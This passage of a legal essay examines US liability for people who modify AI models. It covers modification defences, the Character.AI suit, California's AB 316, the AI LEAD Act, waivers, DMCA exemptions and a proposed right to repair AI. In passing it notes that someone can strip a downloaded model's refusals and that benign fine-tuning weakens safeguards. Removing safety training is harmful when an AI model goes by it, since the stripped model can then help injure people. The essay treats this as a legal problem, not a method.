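A downloaded model fits these cases fairly well. Its safety training works somewhat like Hobart's guard, and the maker has lost control of the copy. If someone strips out the refusals and the model helps to injure a person, a New York court might well reject a design-defect claim against the maker. But New York makes an exception for products that a maker deliberately designed to work without their safety feature, as in a case about a forklift with a removable overhead guard. An injured person could argue that publishing weights for anyone to retrain is much the same. In North Carolina, they could point to the licence, in which the maker expressly consents to modification.

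The duty to warn carries over to AI models most easily. Makers have known since 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, just as Hobart knew about the missing guards. The case for a warning is stronger for models because a person who fine-tunes a recipe model can't see that its refusals have weakened, whereas a butcher can see that a guard is missing. Makers could include a short notice with the weights at almost no cost.

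The modification defence fits a hosted chatbot badly. The model never leaves the company's computers, so a user who writes an odd prompt has used the product without altering it. The company also sees the conversations and can change the model the same day, whereas Hobart could not monitor or change a grinder in somebody else's shop.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies only if the chatbot is a product. The leading decision is Garcia v. Character Technologies, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been talking to characters on the company's app, Character.AI, killed himself. The defendants argued that the app was a service. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions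 within it.

Garcia's complaints about the design included missing age checks, no way to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms. Conway drew partly on an earlier Florida case in which a court treated Lyft's app as a product after a driver, allegedly distracted by it, hit someone. The distinction between design and content works well for a missing age check but is much harder to apply to a model's manner of speaking, which is a design choice that reaches the user only as words. It also suggests that the operator of a companion website faces more legal risk than someone who publishes only a file of weights, since the file has no age checks or reporting button that could be defective.

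Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google contributed the underlying technology, helped integrate it and supplied computing tailored to the company's needs. The judge contrasted this with a case in which a firm helped design a car's seats but did not substantially participate in fitting them into the car. A maker that publishes its weights for anyone to use and never hears from the users looks more like the seat firm, although it could still be liable if the component itself was defective.

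No appeals court reviewed the ruling. In July 2025, Conway denied permission for an early appeal, as National Law Review notes, and the parties settled in January 2026. Law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that wins at this stage may give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases will end.

California may take a different approach. The judge in its social media litigation held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, and the court upheld the verdict in June. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that the state should extend product liability to such features. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* cautions that judges may treat language models differently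 and that appeals courts have not yet settled the main constitutional and statutory questions.

The suits over GPT-4o could test this, since they combine product and negligence claims. The procedural rulings so far have not decided the question, including the coordination order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and the April ruling in the Soelberg suit, which Courthouse News reported. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports.

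An injured user can win even if the software is not legally classified as a product, as the social media verdict shows. But a negligence claim requires evidence of what the defendant knew and did, which is hard to get when the repairer is someone posting anonymously on a forum.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California does not let a repairer defend a lawsuit by blaming the model itself. The state's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff."

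The word "modified" explicitly covers repairers, and the section has no exception for free software. A developer who altered openpilot's driving model could not defeat a claim in California by arguing that the network autonomously failed to brake. A company that compressed a model could not use the same defense if the model began refusing requests again.

However, AB 316 creates no new duty to pay damages. The plaintiff still has to prove carelessness or a defect under the ordinary rules, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The openpilot developer, for example, could use a log to show that the carmaker's cruise control was controlling the speed. A late amendment clarified these limits, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *AB 316*. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce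 opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. The final version seems to pose little risk to companies with ordinary defences.

The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's ban narrow but targeted. No reported decision appears to have applied it yet. AB 316 removes one of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability, blaming the computer. It does much less about another, the problem of many hands, because each person in the chain may still blame the next.

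### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would deal with modifiers more directly. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee the same day. BillTrack50's *US S2937* (2025) lists no progress since. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

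The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue over harm from AI systems. It defines those systems broadly enough to include rule-based insulin software, and it would cover financial and reputational losses, which the European directive leaves out. It distinguishes developers from deployers, and counts anyone who operates a system as a deployer, even if the use is personal.

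A deployer who makes a "substantial modification" would be liable as a developer. The modification must be a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function, design or use that the original developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The original developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by such a change.

These definitions fit open-weight models poorly. Makers publish the weights partly to let people fine-tune them, so an ordinary fine-tune is authorised and expected. It would therefore not be a substantial modification, and the original maker could not use it as a defence. The fine-tuner might still count as a developer, because a developer is anyone who "designs" a system and the bill includes fine-tuning in design. Courts would have to decide, and a volunteer could not easily predict the result.

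The bill also exempts a modification that "solely reduces or mitigates a new or additional risk". The word "solely" makes this very limited protection for repairers. The volunteer in the invented example removed 80 translation errors but added 10, so the exemption might not apply. Even the careful repair to Phi-4 introduced a fault. An exemption for people who made a documented, tested attempt to reduce a risk would protect many more useful repairs, though lawyers would argue about how much testing was enough.

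The bill's most useful provision could make a deployer liable to the same extent as the developer when the developer can't pay or American courts can't reach it. If the bill had been law when Anki collapsed, a company operating its robots afterwards could have been liable for Anki's own mistakes. The provision would help injured people but could also deter companies from taking over abandoned products. When the developer is solvent and in court, the judge must release a deployer who did nothing wrong. If both contributed to the harm, each is liable for the portion it caused, which assumes that those portions can be determined.

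In autumn 2026, Hawley said he would propose a further bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A House Democrat has also circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### What a waiver can do

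American courts enforce waivers more readily than European courts would under the new directive. In many states, an adult who signs a clear waiver before a risky activity such as a skiing lesson gives up the right to sue over ordinary carelessness. The waiver usually doesn't cover gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or deliberate harm, and courts may reject it for essential services such as medical treatment.

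By contrast, a business that sells a defective product generally can't use a disclaimer to escape strict liability for a consumer's physical injury. The dispute over whether a chatbot is a product or a service therefore also affects how well its terms protect the company that offers it. just4o.chat's terms would be more likely to protect it against an adult customer's claim if a court considered the site a service, and much less likely if the court treated it as a product or if the site had ignored repeated reports of dangerous conversations. A child can usually cancel the contract, as Garcia tried to do on her late son's behalf.

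An invalid waiver may still help the company as a warning. Under the Florida law applied in Conway, a person who already knew about a risk can't win a claim that the company failed to warn them about it. Terms that describe the danger frankly could therefore defeat that claim even if the promise not to sue is unenforceable. They wouldn't defeat a claim that the design itself was dangerous.

A licence that provides free software "as is" has a similar effect on the person who accepts it. It can remove implied promises about quality, and it is evidence that the user knew the software might fail. A volunteer who clearly labels software as experimental is in a much better position than one who calls it safe. But the licence does not excuse recklessness, and a court may also ask whether the user agreed to it.

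A user's waiver does not affect an injured bystander, who never agreed to it. In Elmore v. American Motors, a 1969 case about a car that went out of control and hit another, California's highest court held that bystanders could also claim under strict liability. The court thought bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect the product or choose another. The AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable even against users.

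### Permission to open the product

Liability law applies after a repair goes wrong, but other laws determine whether the owner may attempt the repair at all. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including the software inside a device, even if the owner makes no pirated copy.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from the ban on bypassing digital locks. The current exemptions, from October 2024, allow people to bypass locks to repair many consumer and medical devices, and to repair or lawfully modify cars. If a carmaker protected its steering messages with a secret key, an owner who extracted the key to install openpilot might rely on the car exemption. But the exemptions don't lift the separate ban on distributing tools for bypassing locks, so an owner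 with the skill to bypass a lock may still be unable to give others the means to do so.

Section 1201 matters little for most of the repairs to language models. Phi-4 and R1 came without a lock. GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers, so its users have no copy to unlock, and breaking into the servers would be a crime under other laws. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to test generative AI for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office thought the research worthwhile but recommended against an exemption, because the researchers' main obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which section 1201 doesn't control.

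State repair laws go further by requiring manufacturers to help. EFF names New York, Minnesota, California, Colorado and Oregon among the states that have passed them. Washington and Texas followed in 2025, and the Texas law took effect in September 2026. The laws for consumer electronics generally require manufacturers to give owners and independent shops the parts, tools and manuals that authorised repairers get. These laws commonly exclude cars and medical devices, so they do little for openpilot's users or people with insulin pumps.

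Right-to-repair laws would also do little for a chatbot's users, even if a court read them broadly enough to cover chatbots. They are written for manufacturers that already have authorised repairers whose manuals they can share, but OpenAI never had such repairers for GPT-4o. The laws also mostly concern restoring a device to the condition its maker intended, whereas many people who retrain a model want to change how it was designed to behave.

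### A right to repair AI

Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, wants to extend the right to repair to AI. According to its summary, her TED talk *Your right to repair AI systems* proposes ways for everyone to report problems, patch updates or even retrain the technology. In an essay for WIRED, she suggested that users could run diagnostics on a system and see when the company had fixed the faults they found. Outside groups such as ethical hackers could publish patches, and a customer could hire an accredited evaluator to examine and adapt a system.

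Diagnostics and reports would be the easiest to provide. A company would need to tell users which version of a model they were using, keep that version fixed for a stated period, publish its tests and answer reports. It would not need to release the weights. With these measures, Perplexity's customers would have known that they were using a compressed copy, and GPT-4o's users might have received proper notice and a comparison with the replacement.

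A right to patch or retrain requires much more access. With a hosted model, the company could offer fine-tuning on its own machines, where it could still monitor and withdraw the modified model. A right to the weights would let users keep a model for good, but the company could never recall the copies. That is a bad trade-off for a model like GPT-4o while courts are still examining whether it contributed to deaths. Releasing the weights makes more sense for a home robot whose maker has gone bankrupt, since owners would otherwise often have to throw the robot away.

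Fixes to a model are harder to check than a repaired phone, which the owner can just switch on. The maker is the obvious reviewer because it knows how it trained the model, but it has a conflict of interest when the repair keeps an old product in use or removes a restriction the maker wanted. Chowdhury's accredited evaluators would be more independent if someone other than the maker chose them, but they would also cost money and take time. The FDA took about two years to clear Tidepool's version of Loop, which is reasonable for software that doses insulin but far too long for a misplaced marker in a chat template.

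The amount of checking should depend on whom a mistake could hurt. A person who patches a private translation tool needs no permission, but a repair to software that controls a car or a drug dose should need an outside check before strangers use it.

Chowdhury's proposal is least useful for deciding who pays for a bad repair. Some repair laws, including New York's, protect the manufacturer from liability for damage that an owner or independent shop causes during a repair. An AI repair law could do the same, provided that the maker loses the protection if it hid a known weakness from repairers. Without any protection, the maker would have a strong reason to refuse access.

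Businesses that sell repairs could carry insurance and add the cost to their prices, and insurers would probably require some testing. Volunteers can't pass on the cost, so bystanders injured by their repairs would need public compensation of the kind the European directive allows.
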